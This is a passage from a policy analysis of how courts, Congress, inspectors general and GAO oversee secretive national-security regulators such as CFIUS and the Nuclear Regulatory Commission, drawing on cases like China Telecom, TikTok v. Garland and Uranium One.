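China Telecom had a real chance to respond, filing a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits and later another 62 pages. In court, it did not dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it or that the company could monitor and misroute American communications, but it argued that the danger was speculative. Judge Harry Edwards answered in the D.C. Circuit's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) that the commission did not have to wait for an attack. He also found that the company had broken its 2007 promises to the U.S. government by letting foreign affiliates access American records and by failing to report two applications.

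China Telecom wanted to search the classified file for anything that might help it. Edwards wrote that the judges had read the file themselves and found no "potentially exculpatory evidence". They also gave the secret evidence no weight against the company. This approach is sensible, but judges have to guess what would help the company. An intercepted remark might look neutral to a judge even though the company's engineers could easily explain it.

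Edwards also weighed the Mathews v. Eldridge factors and put a low value on extra procedures because China Telecom had not shown how they would have changed the outcome. That reasoning was fair for a live hearing, since the important facts were undisputed. It is harder to apply to secret evidence, because a company can't explain how it would use a document it hasn't seen.

The Supreme Court took a similar course in January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, when it upheld the 2024 law to force a sale of TikTok. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the justices stated in a footnote that they had relied only on the public record. As in China Telecom's case, neither side seriously disputed the main facts about the company's capabilities. TikTok collected a great deal of data on 170 million American users, and Chinese law could require its owner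 to hand data over. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to ask, but the Court gave the government's judgement on that point "substantial respect".

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered the classified evidence. "Efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns," he wrote. He quoted Greene v. McElroy, a 1959 case about an engineer who lost his security clearance, and therefore his job, because of statements he was not allowed to see. Gorsuch thought courts might be able to use classified evidence while still letting the other side show it was untrue, and he suggested that Congress or the judiciary's rules committee consider the problem.

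Deciding this way may let courts avoid a difficult question, but it protects the company in one important respect, because no court uses evidence against the company that the company couldn't answer. It also gives regulators a reason to put as much as they can into the unclassified record. An agency that knows it may have to win on public evidence will look for ownership records and published laws before it relies on intercepted communications.

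But the public evidence doesn't have to be very strong. In both cases, judges deferred to the government's prediction about what China might do, which the companies most wanted to contest. Secret evidence could matter a great deal to that prediction, because intelligence might show that China had already tried to use the company, or that it had shown no interest. The Supreme Court did not mention checking the TikTok file for anything favourable to the company, as Edwards had done for China Telecom.

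Excluding the evidence in court also can't remove its influence on the original decision. The commissioners who revoked China Telecom's authorisations had considered the classified exhibit, but wrote that it was "not necessary" to support their findings and only supported them further. The judges could therefore review the decision on the unclassified record, but nobody can know whether the commissioners would have voted the same way without the exhibit. In a case with a weaker public record, such as DJI's, a court may have to read what officials withheld. The China Telecom and TikTok rulings don't settle what a company should get in that situation.

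### How often does the government win?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often regulators win when judges review secret evidence alone. The four available examples, China Telecom and three criminal appeals that Edwards cited, all favour the government. In the appeals, from 2014, 2020 and 2021, judges had examined surveillance files and found nothing that would have materially helped the defendant. But Edwards was citing cases that supported his approach, so they are not a fair sample.

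The surveillance court has better statistics, but they cover requests to collect intelligence, not regulators' decisions. The court's approval rate also depends on the source, because the Justice Department reports final applications, while the courts count proposed ones, including drafts that the government may change or drop before formally filing them. If officials withdraw a request after learning that a judge has doubts, the Justice Department's figures will make the court look more compliant than it was.

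Even a complete record of the government's wins would be hard to interpret, because officials choose which cases to defend. Suppose 100 cases depend on secret evidence, and the evidence is weak in 20. Officials settle 15 of the weak cases and take the other 85 to court. If the judges catch all five remaining weak cases, the government wins 80 of 85, or 94 per cent. If they catch none, it wins all 85. Perfect scrutiny and no scrutiny would therefore produce win rates only six percentage points apart, and much of the benefit of good scrutiny would be in the settlements, which the win rate leaves out.

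Companies also choose which cases to bring. A company may sue if it has a good answer to the public evidence, but give up if it suspects the secret evidence includes a damaging intercept. A high government win rate could therefore mean that judges defer too much, that officials litigate only strong cases, or both. A more useful study would compare the secret files with what judges wrote about them, which would require researchers with security clearances.

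### Who can challenge an approval?

These methods apply only once somebody has gone to court. A company that a regulator blocks has an obvious injury and a decision to challenge. If the regulator approves something dangerous, the applicant has no reason to sue, and the people at risk may not know. Even if they do, they have to show a concrete injury, and a higher risk of future espionage or sabotage is hard to present as one. Courts therefore mostly hear that security regulators are too strict, as Congress does.

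Nuclear licensing is a partial exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone "whose interest may be affected" by a licensing proceeding can request a hearing, and a party can challenge the final decision in a federal appeals court. In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Pacific Gas & Electric applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The Sierra Club, a resident and a local group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace requested a hearing. They wanted the commission to study how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the surrounding area.

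In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the commission's refusal to study the environmental effects of an attack on a nuclear plant. The commission argued that an attack was too speculative to analyse and that a public environmental review was the wrong place for sensitive security matters. Judge Sidney Thomas found that the refusal violated the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. He reasoned that the commission could hardly call an attack remote and speculative while conducting a "top to bottom" security review to prevent one, and that it didn't need an exact probability to study likely weapons and the plant's weak points.

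Secrecy did not excuse the commission either. Thomas accepted that it might have to change its procedures and withhold its results. But it could still take information from the public, even if it could share little in return.

The commission's staff then prepared a new assessment. They estimated that even the most severe plausible attacks would expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem of radiation, the annual limit for American nuclear workers. They did not disclose which attacks they had considered. Because the estimated dose was so small, Mothers for Peace suspected that the staff had left out the scenario that worried the group most, in which an attacker sets fire to the fuel and its metal casing and contaminates a wide area. The group asked for a closed hearing where it could examine the evidence with safeguards against disclosure. The commission refused again, saying that the risk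 of sharing security information outweighed any benefit.

This time the group lost. In the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), Thomas held that neither statute required a closed hearing, even if the group's lawyer and expert had the right clearances. He relied on the staff's assurance to the commission that they knew about the fire scenario and that it did not change their conclusion. His opinion does not mention any private review by the judges of the secret analysis.

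The commission had a serious reason for caution, because a useful hearing would have had to discuss which attacks could succeed and how guards would respond, and a leak could help someone plan an attack. But a cleared expert might have found a mistake in the staff's assumptions. Without one, nobody outside the government could check the commission's work, including the neighbours who had won the right to have it study the danger.

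Other courts have given neighbours less. In March 2009 the Third Circuit held that the commission did not have to consider a terrorist airstrike before renewing a New Jersey reactor's licence for 20 years, as Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) explains. The Ninth Circuit later applied its own rule to a government laboratory that handled dangerous germs, and found the terrorism review there sufficient.

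Mothers for Peace could pursue its challenge as far as it did because Congress had given affected people the right to request a hearing and the commission had published a notice inviting such requests. CFIUS negotiates its approvals in confidence and holds no public hearings, so people living beside a site it wrongly cleared would have no such proceeding to join.

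## What do legislators learn from closed briefings and annual reports?

When CFIUS clears a foreign purchase after a full review, a few members of Congress find out, even if nobody could challenge the approval in court. But they find out only after the decision, and they are not allowed to repeat most of what they learn. Other legislators and the public have to rely on an annual report that leaves out the companies' names.

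### What CFIUS must tell Congress

If CFIUS clears a deal within its first 45 days, the Treasury Secretary and the head of the agency that led the case must send Congress a certified notice. If the committee investigated further before clearing the deal, they must send a certified report instead. Under the U.S. Code, each document must describe what the committee did, identify the factors that decided the case, and certify that no national security concerns remain unresolved. The two officials can delegate signing only to other senior officials.

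These certificates go to the party leaders in each chamber, and to the chair and senior minority member of the Senate Banking Committee, the House Financial Services Committee and any committee that oversees the lead agency. When a deal involves critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the local senators and representative get one too. The House and Senate intelligence committees instead receive the secret analysis behind CFIUS's conclusion, which is the Director of National Intelligence's assessment of the threat. Nobody has the job of comparing that analysis with the conclusion in the certificates.

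Anyone entitled to a certificate can also request a briefing, which staff with security clearances can receive. But CFIUS has to give briefings only on deals it has finished with, or on whether companies are keeping to their security conditions. *A Tale of Two Statutes*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, contrasts this with the law on economic sanctions, which requires the President to report to Congress immediately after using emergency powers, and then at least every six months.

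Some legislators have preferred not to hear about deals earlier. At a 2006 hearing that the note quotes, Representative Barney Frank warned that confidential advance notice would invite insider trading, and Representative Joseph Crowley worried about letting politics into the process. A member who knew about a pending takeover might also come under pressure from a rival bidder in the district. But if Congress waits, it can't question a mistake before it takes effect, and the mistake is then hard to undo. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the companies normally get a "safe harbor", meaning that the government won't review the deal again unless the companies misled the committee or broke their security agreement.

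Still, the certificates cover deals that CFIUS let through, which partly makes up for the tendency of lawsuits and complaints to focus on excessive strictness. They do not cover deals that companies gave up under pressure, because officials could hardly certify that they had resolved their concerns about those deals. If CFIUS recommends that the President block a deal, it must tell Congress in the classified version of its annual report and brief members who ask.

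### Unclassified but still confidential

A legislator may be unable to repeat something from a CFIUS briefing even if it is not classified. Congress exempted everything that companies file with CFIUS from the Freedom of Information Act and barred officials from making it public. CFIUS has to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with a few exceptions. Officials can share the material with Congress, but the members and staff who receive it must follow the same confidentiality rules. Officials can give business information that identifies a particular company only to a committee that has promised to keep it confidential.

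These rules encourage companies to be candid with CFIUS about their owners, customers and technology by keeping the file from competitors. They also limit the risk that news of a review will move a share price. But they can keep the government's mistakes from the public too. Suppose a senator learns in a briefing that officials overlooked a buyer's second shareholder, whose name appears in the company's filing. The senator can complain to the Treasury or propose a change in the law, but can't explain to the public what went wrong unless the company agrees.

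### What can a reader infer from the annual report?

CFIUS must send its annual report to the leaders of its oversight committees before July 31. It also publishes an unclassified version without company names. The table compares the 2025 figures with those for 2024. CFIUS did not report the number of penalties for 2025. The 2024 enforcement figures come from Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

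| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Short filings (declarations) | 116 | 140 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Investigations | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 49 | 61 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 2 |
| Visits to check compliance | 79 | 40 |
| Civil penalties | 5 | None mentioned |

The figures for notices count every filing, so a deal that is refiled is counted more than once. Companies often withdraw their notice and file a new one if negotiations are still going on when the deadline approaches, because this restarts the clock. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the share of notices withdrawn and refiled at 25 per cent in 2025, up from 18 per cent in 2023. These repeat filings can make comparisons between countries quite misleading. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country, but when CFIUS counted each deal only once,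 the top three countries were Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada.

The figures on speed also need careful reading. CFIUS cleared 67 per cent of deals within the first stage of its process, but Clifford Chance points out that this figure counts only days when the legal clock was running. The clock stops whenever government funding lapses, and such lapses stopped it for more than 120 days in total.

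Withdrawals can also hide refusals. Companies replaced 51 of the 61 notices they withdrew in 2025 with new ones. They abandoned the other ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. In the remaining seven, either CFIUS found no conditions that would remove the risk, which was in effect a refusal, or the companies rejected its terms, which may only mean that the deal would no longer make money. CFIUS reports both outcomes as a single number, so a reader can't tell how many deals it refused. The three commercial failures might also include a buyer who gave up because the review took too long.

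Those seven and the two presidential decisions make nine deals that ended over security in 2025, and some of the deals that companies refiled may have failed later. Over the ten years to 2025, companies withdrew 555 notices, while Presidents made nine decisions. Withdrawals are the better measure of CFIUS's reach, as McCusker argues, but the total overstates the committee's effect because companies often withdraw just to get more time.

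The enforcement figures are even less informative. CFIUS was monitoring 234 security agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025, but officials made about half as many site visits that year as in 2024. CFIUS does not explain the fall, although the government shutdown that autumn may have contributed. In two cases, it formally found that companies had failed to make a mandatory filing. It also says that many violations of security agreements do not lead to a penalty, but it does not say how many violations it found. Legislators would have to ask for a briefing to learn whether companies comply with their agreements and conditions.

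Congress requires CFIUS to assess whether foreign countries or companies have a coordinated strategy to buy American makers of critical technology. CFIUS said it could not give a "meaningful summary" of the intelligence agencies' answer without classified information. It then listed the number of such deals from each country, but those counts don't show whether anyone coordinated the deals.

### The argument over Uranium One

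In 2010 CFIUS approved the sale of a controlling stake in Uranium One, a Canadian company with uranium mines in the United States, to Russia's state nuclear company. Several House Republicans had asked the Treasury Secretary to stop it. In October 2016 Donald Trump told a campaign rally that Hillary Clinton, who had sat on CFIUS as Secretary of State, had given Russia a fifth of America's uranium. *A Tale of Two Statutes* recounts that a year later House Republicans opened an investigation into whether her conflicts of interest had affected the review.

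Anyone could check parts of the accusation against public facts. Clinton was one of nine voting members and could not have approved the sale alone. Uranium One's American operations had about a fifth of the country's licensed production capacity, not a fifth of its uranium, and exporting any of the uranium required a separate licence. But people outside the government could not check how CFIUS had weighed the risk. The note quotes two New York Times reporters who wrote that the secrecy made it hard to know whether the committee had balanced better relations with Russia against the danger of Russian control.

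The rules on certified reports were already in force in 2010, so leaders of both parties should have received one. The report would have stated that no security concerns remained and listed the main factors, but the statute did not require officials to explain what each agency had argued. The members who received it also could not have published it to settle the argument seven years later.

In this case, secrecy may have hurt the regulator more than it helped. If CFIUS had good reasons for approving the sale, it could not show them to the public, and its critics could offer whatever explanation they liked. The dispute shows that a confidential assurance to a few legislators does little to persuade anybody else, especially once the approval has become an election issue. It does not show that the approval was corrupt or unsafe, and a later Justice Department review ended without charges.

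### When a briefing looks like consent

Legislators face a harder problem when officials tell them about a secret programme and later treat them as having approved it. The best-known example involves the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that, since 1980, the President has been able to tell only these eight about an especially sensitive covert action. Congress created the arrangement after President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees about his attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh suggested that future Presidents could tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody" in Congress would know.

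After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency intercept, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people in the United States it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. His administration at first told only the four leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees about the program, according to FAS's *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. No statute provides for briefing only those four.

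Senator Jay Rockefeller was briefed on July 17, 2003, and sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. Media Matters (2006) reprinted part of the letter. Rockefeller pointed out that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff or counsel, and wrote that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

The New York Times revealed the domestic wiretapping programme in December 2005. *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* (Shrader, 2005) reported that Bush and his advisers then suggested Congress had fully examined the programme in briefings. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, had raised concerns in a classified letter. Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, his successor as leader of the Senate Democrats, said officials had left out important details. The White House press secretary answered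 that they "were briefed and informed".

Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had attended similar briefings and found Rockefeller's complaint unconvincing. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he was "puzzled" by the letter and thought Rockefeller could have asked for committee action or legislation.

The two sides also disagreed about what the legislators had said at the meeting. On March 10, 2004, White House officials called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting about the programme, according to a timeline by EFF, a digital rights group. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales testified in 2007 that the leaders' consensus had been to continue it. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle all denied this, according to *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, from Nancy Pelosi's office. A formal committee vote would have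 left a record of who agreed to what, but officials do not have to hold one at a briefing.

Roberts had a reasonable point about the law. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute stops the leaders of an intelligence committee from sharing what they have heard with its other members, and that leaders have sometimes done so. The Constitution also protects what members say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that prosecutors could not question him about it.

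But if a member breaks the custom, the executive branch may stop sharing information, the chamber can discipline the member, and voters may blame the member for any harm. Members also have difficulty finding out whether colleagues would share a concern without first telling them the secret. Rockefeller could have pushed for legislation, as Roberts suggested, but he would have had to persuade senators who did not know what it was for.

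Congress improved the rules for covert action in 2010. The President must now give written reasons for restricting a notification. Within 180 days, the President must either inform the full intelligence committees or explain to all their members why the restriction should continue. CFIUS briefings avoid one of Rockefeller's problems because the law allows cleared staff to take part. But officials could still respond to a later scandal by pointing out that both parties' leaders had received a certificate and nobody had objected.

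Closed sessions still draw similar complaints. In December 2026, Representative Mike Turner, a Republican, criticised how the House was examining Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China, which the Commerce Department controls through export licences. According to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026), he said the House session was open to only a few members and excluded the Intelligence Committee, and that members could not share information even in classified settings. The Senate, by contrast, had held an open hearing.

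### A committee with real power

Congress once had much more control over a secretive civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons and later licensed nuclear power stations. From 1946 to 1977, nuclear policy was overseen by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. By law, the commission had to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so it could not wait until a decision was final to report it. The joint committee had its own cleared and technically trained staff. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and by the 1960s it was drafting the laws that authorised the commission's whole budget.

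A dispute in 1956 shows what those powers could achieve. A company wanted to build an experimental reactor, later called Fermi 1, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it would be safe there. Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress about the report. The joint committee asked for a copy, but the commission would provide one only if legislators kept it confidential. The committee refused, and its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, alerted the governor of Michigan.

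The commission granted the construction permit anyway. But in 1957 Congress passed a law that gave the safety advisers a permanent role, required the commission to publish their reports on reactor applications except for classified parts, and required public hearings. The legislators had turned down a secret that would have prevented them from speaking, and they had enough power to change the rules for later cases. (Fermi 1 suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, without a serious release of radiation.)

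The same 1957 law limited how much the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident and committed the government to covering part of the damage. Supporters argued that private companies would not build reactors without the law. Critics came to see the joint committee as an advocate for the industry it was supposed to watch. The committee had often pressed the commission to develop reactors and weapons faster, and Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in their 1963 book *Government of the Atom* that it had taken over much of the executive's role in making nuclear policy. By the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power doubted that the committee would give their safety concerns a fair hearing. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

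The joint committee's enthusiasm is understandable, because members who cared about nuclear technology were the most likely to want a seat, and some stayed for decades. They became experts, but they learned much of what they knew from the people they were overseeing, and secrecy kept most outside critics from offering a serious alternative view. Members could also claim credit for new reactors, whereas nobody might notice if a safer design prevented an accident. The committee's access and power therefore made it effective but not impartial. Splitting oversight among several committees reduces the risk of such bias, but it can also leave each committee with only part of the information, as with CFIUS's certificates and threat analyses.

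### Why don't members push harder?

In her essay on intelligence oversight, Zegart blames electoral incentives. Voters rarely know or care whether their representative spent months studying a secret agency, so members seeking re-election have better uses for their time. She argues that Congress has also made its intelligence committees needlessly weak by limiting how long members can serve on them (the Senate dropped its limit in 2004) and by leaving most power over spending with separate appropriations committees. The members who know most about a programme therefore often can't cut its budget themselves.

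Legislators have somewhat stronger incentives to oversee CFIUS than to oversee an intelligence agency, because a foreign takeover can threaten jobs or a well-known company in a member's district. But that draws their attention to famous deals, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. A foreign investor's small stake in a company that makes a crucial electronic component could be dangerous, but few voters will hear about it.

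Elections can occasionally have the opposite effect. In the interview in which Turner complained about the closed House session, Representative Don Bacon partly attributed Republicans' new interest in the chip sales to their heavy losses in the November 2026 elections. He thought the party had mostly been a "rubber stamp" for the administration during the previous two years. Some members had already started asking questions. On November 12, three Republican committee chairmen announced a second request for Nvidia to brief Congress and asked Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler to appear, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Even chairmen from the President's party had to ask twice, which suggests that officials and companies expect few consequences for delaying.

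### Do reporting duties work?

Officials sometimes report late, and outsiders can't always tell. The public did not see CFIUS's report for 2015 until September 2017, more than a year after the deadline for sending it to Congress. *A Tale of Two Statutes* cites lawyers at Steptoe, who blamed the delay on a heavy caseload and a lack of political appointees at the Treasury and other agencies. CFIUS published its report for 2025 much faster, on August 7, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025* (2026). But Congress receives its version before the public does, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains. A late public version therefore does not prove that CFIUS missed its deadline, and the public can't check when Congress received the original.

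It can be even harder to find out whether officials have followed the rules for secret notifications. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service still did not know whether Presidents had given the required reasons for limiting a notification to the Gang of Eight, or whether the eight had ever decided to tell the full committees, as the law's sponsors intended. Even a report that arrives on time can be nearly useless if officials leave out the explanation Congress asked for, as happened with the identical letters about Anthropic.

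Reports have had more effect when legislators gave them legal consequences, as they did with the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. In other cases, Congress demanded a report because the press had already revealed the secret. In 2008, more than two years after the New York Times revealed Bush's surveillance programme, Congress ordered a full review of it. The Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community (2009) carried out the review, reported to the intelligence and judiciary committees, and published an unclassified version. This gave the public an official account of a programme that a few legislators had known about for years.

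CFIUS's certified notices came out of a public controversy. In early 2006 many legislators learned from the news that CFIUS had let DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, take over operations at several American ports. The uproar helped produce the 2007 law that required CFIUS to certify its clearances to Congress, so that some legislators would hear about later deals from the government.

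### Can Congress use its control of money?

The DP World dispute also shows how quickly Congress can act when it threatens to withhold money. In March 2006 the House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to block the takeover through an emergency spending bill. The next day, before the bill had become law, the company announced that it would give up the American port operations. CFIUS had already cleared the deal, and many of the legislators who opposed it had not seen the evidence. Their success shows that Congress has power over such a regulator, but it is not evidence that Congress used that power wisely.

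The threat is weaker for secret programmes because fewer members know what they are paying for. Congress has no legal power to veto a covert action. The Congressional Research Service explains that the CIA can start one with money from a reserve fund, but usually has to ask Congress to refill the fund each year. The Gang of Eight could urge colleagues to refuse, but they would first have to tell the intelligence committees about the operation. Officials may also try to evade a refusal. After Congress cut off money for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in 1984, Reagan administration officials secretly funded them with profits from arms sales to Iran.

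Congress can put financial pressure on CFIUS in several ways. The committee can charge filing fees only to the extent that appropriations laws allow, so it can't escape legislators' control by raising its own money. The 2018 reforms also required the Treasury to testify each year about CFIUS's resources and management, which gave members a chance to connect its funding with its performance. But Congress set the requirement to expire in August 2025.

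A general funding cut would also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. When the government runs out of money, the deadlines that protect companies stop, but CFIUS keeps its power over their deals. A buyer may have to wait months longer, while the officials who withheld information from Congress face no deadline. It would make more sense for Congress to set a narrower condition, such as holding back part of the Treasury's budget for investment reviews until CFIUS reports how many deals it has effectively refused and how many companies have broken their security agreements. Officials could provide both numbers without naming a company or revealing an intelligence source.

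## Can inspectors general and auditors get in?

An inspector general can often read the file that CFIUS withholds from companies and only summarises for Congress. Every cabinet department has an inspector general, an internal investigator who reports to both the department's head and Congress and can start an audit without waiting for a complaint or a lawsuit. But the heads of four departments that vote on CFIUS, including the Treasury, can stop an audit on security grounds, and the President can dismiss inspectors general. The Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, has no power to stop an audit.

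### What can an inspector general demand?

Congress created most of these offices through the Inspector General Act of 1978, after its investigators found weak auditing at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), senators wanted to remove the conflict of interest that arises when a programme's manager also controls its auditors. There are now 70 statutory inspectors general.

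The U.S. Code entitles an inspector general to timely access to all records "available to" the department that relate to its programmes. This right applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless Congress has passed a law that expressly names the inspector general and limits access. The confidentiality rules for CFIUS filings would therefore not, by themselves, keep out the Treasury's inspector general. An inspector general can also subpoena documents from private companies and question people under oath.

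Unlike anyone described so far, an auditor with that access could compare the intelligence agencies' threat analysis with the conclusion that CFIUS certified to Congress, or check a sample of approved deals, which rarely draw complaints, for anything officials missed.

Inspectors general cannot order anyone to change a decision. A department's head has six months to respond to an audit's recommendations and a year from the report to finish acting on them. If the head misses the one-year deadline, the inspector general must keep listing the matter in reports to Congress. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the inspector general can write a "seven-day letter", which the head must pass to Congress unaltered within a week. Inspectors general must post most audits online within three days, but they may not publish classified information.

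The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics think inspectors general spend too much time checking compliance and too little evaluating whether programmes work. A compliance audit of CFIUS might show that officials met every deadline, but not whether they judged the threats correctly.

### Who can stop an audit?

A department's head generally may not "prevent or prohibit" an inspector general's audit or investigation, according to the copy of the statute in FedLexGraph's *Inspectors General*. Congress made exceptions for agencies with sensitive work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, counted seven in *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009): the Departments of Defense, the Treasury, Homeland Security and Justice, the Postal Service, the Federal Reserve Board and the CIA. In 2010 Congress gave the Director of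 National Intelligence a similar power over a new inspector general for the intelligence agencies.

The table applies this to CFIUS's nine voting members and the Director of National Intelligence, who does not vote.

| Member of CFIUS | Has an inspector general? | Can its head stop an audit on security grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury (chair) | Yes | Yes |
| Defense | Yes | Yes |
| Homeland Security | Yes | Yes |
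| Justice | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce | Yes | No |
| Energy | Yes | No |
| State | Yes | No |
| US Trade Representative | No | Not applicable |
| White House science office | No | Not applicable |
| Director of National Intelligence | Yes | Yes |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is not on GAO's list either, even though it too relies on intelligence.

The Treasury's exception closely fits the work of CFIUS. Under the U.S. Code, it covers intelligence matters and policy deliberations whose disclosure could significantly influence "the economy or market behavior". A review of a large takeover could easily involve both. The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS and can therefore stop an audit of his or her own committee. The Defense Secretary's power to stop audits, also in the U.S. Code, covers operational plans, intelligence, and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

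Congress must be told when either Secretary uses the power. The Treasury Secretary must give the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general must send Congress a copy within 30 days. At the Defense Department, the inspector general has 30 days to report that the Secretary has intervened, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to explain why. The Treasury provision names the tax and general oversight committees. Its reference to "other appropriate committees" should also cover the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees, which oversee CFIUS but aren't named.

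When GAO asked the seven agencies' inspectors general in 2009, they knew of only one time an agency head had used this power to restrict an inspector general's work. In January 1998 the Attorney General told the Justice Department's inspector general to hold back a report on how the department had handled allegations linking the CIA, the Nicaraguan Contra rebels and crack cocaine, because she was worried about an ongoing drug investigation. That investigation ended a few months later, and the inspector general published the report unchanged in July.

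That example is reassuring, and the duty to tell Congress probably discourages frivolous use. But GAO's figures cover only formal orders. They would not include cases where an inspector general, expecting a refusal, chooses another subject or agrees to a narrower audit after a private conversation with the Secretary's staff.

### The FBI's refusals

Officials can also deny an inspector general access to records by disputing what the office is legally entitled to see. Starting in 2010, the FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, including grand jury testimony, wiretap material and consumer credit information. The bureau's lawyers argued that other statutes placed limits on who could receive these records, and that a general right to "all records" did not override them.

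In July 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other executive agencies treat as binding, partly agreed with the FBI. It concluded that the inspector general could have the records for many reviews but not all. The legal argument for this was respectable, because grand jury secrecy protects witnesses and courts don't normally assume that Congress meant to repeal a specific protection by using a broad phrase elsewhere.

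In practice, though, the inspector general had to ask the people under review for permission. Light (2015) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the inspector general would have to show cause for access, when it should have been the Attorney General who had to show cause for refusing it. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on All Means All* that secret programmes are particularly prone to waste and abuse, and that withholding records from inspectors general withholds them from Congress by extension.

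Congress settled most of the dispute in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which made inspectors general's right of access apply despite other laws. But an inspector general outside the Justice Department has to ask the Attorney General for grand jury material, and the Attorney General can refuse if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or significantly harm American trade or economic interests.

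The Act left the security exceptions in force, because it preserves provisions that expressly name the inspector general and limit what the office can do. The exceptions have also become broader since 2009, when GAO described powers to stop audits, investigations and subpoenas. Under the current text, the Treasury and Defense Secretaries can also stop an inspector general from "accessing information", and so can the Attorney General, according to an unofficial copy of the U.S. Code. An inspector general at the Treasury therefore has a strong claim to see a CFIUS file, but loses almost all of it if the Secretary objects.

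### One committee, many inspectors general

Most inspectors general can examine only their own department. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the American effort to rebuild Afghanistan's security forces. The Defense Department's inspector general could audit the military's part in training the Afghan air force, but not the other departments' work. Congress therefore set up a special inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, who could trace spending through every agency involved. That office has since closed, and no special inspector general is operating now.

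CFIUS has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Treasury's inspector general can review how the Treasury ran a case, and the Defense Department's inspector general can review what that department recommended. If the decision went wrong because one department misunderstood another, each inspector general may see only one side of the misunderstanding.

An inspector general can ask another agency for help, but that agency must cooperate only as far as is "practicable" and consistent with its own rules. The inspector general can't subpoena a federal agency, and can respond to an unreasonable refusal only by reporting it to the head of the inspector general's own department.

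Suppose Commerce's inspector general wanted to know whether CAISSI had relied on a mistaken intelligence report about an AI company. If CAISSI had a copy, the inspector general could demand it, and the Commerce Secretary could not stop the audit. But if an intelligence agency had only briefed CAISSI's staff and kept the report, the inspector general would have to ask that agency for it and might get nothing. The agency's own inspector general could read the report but would have no authority to judge what Commerce did with it. The White House, which reportedly has a role in CAISSI's work, has no inspector general.

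Inspectors general can work together, as they did in the joint review of President Bush's surveillance programme. From 2000 to 2007 Congress also required the inspectors general of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to review export controls on sensitive technology every year, in consultation with the CIA and the FBI. Nine inspectors general for financial regulators share information and study common problems through a permanent council chaired by the Treasury's inspector general, but CFIUS has no equivalent council.

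The Treasury's inspector general has looked at how CFIUS reports to Congress. In the 2007 law that overhauled the committee, Congress ordered an investigation into why the Treasury had failed to send required reports on foreign strategies to buy American technology companies. An auditor could answer that question without reassessing anyone's judgment about a threat. But no inspector general seems to have published a review of how CFIUS weighed the intelligence in a particular case.

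### What GAO found at CFIUS

GAO can audit across departments because it works for Congress and belongs to none of them. Its reviews of CFIUS have mostly concerned staff and management. In February 2018 it reported that the number of deals CFIUS reviewed had grown by 55 per cent between 2011 and 2016, while the staff assigned to them had grown by 11 per cent. It recommended that the Treasury work out with the other agencies how many people the committee needed. Six months later, Congress gave the committee a dedicated fund and special hiring powers in FIRRMA. GAO's findings helped make the case for more resources, though lawmakers were already worried about Chinese investment and might well have acted anyway.

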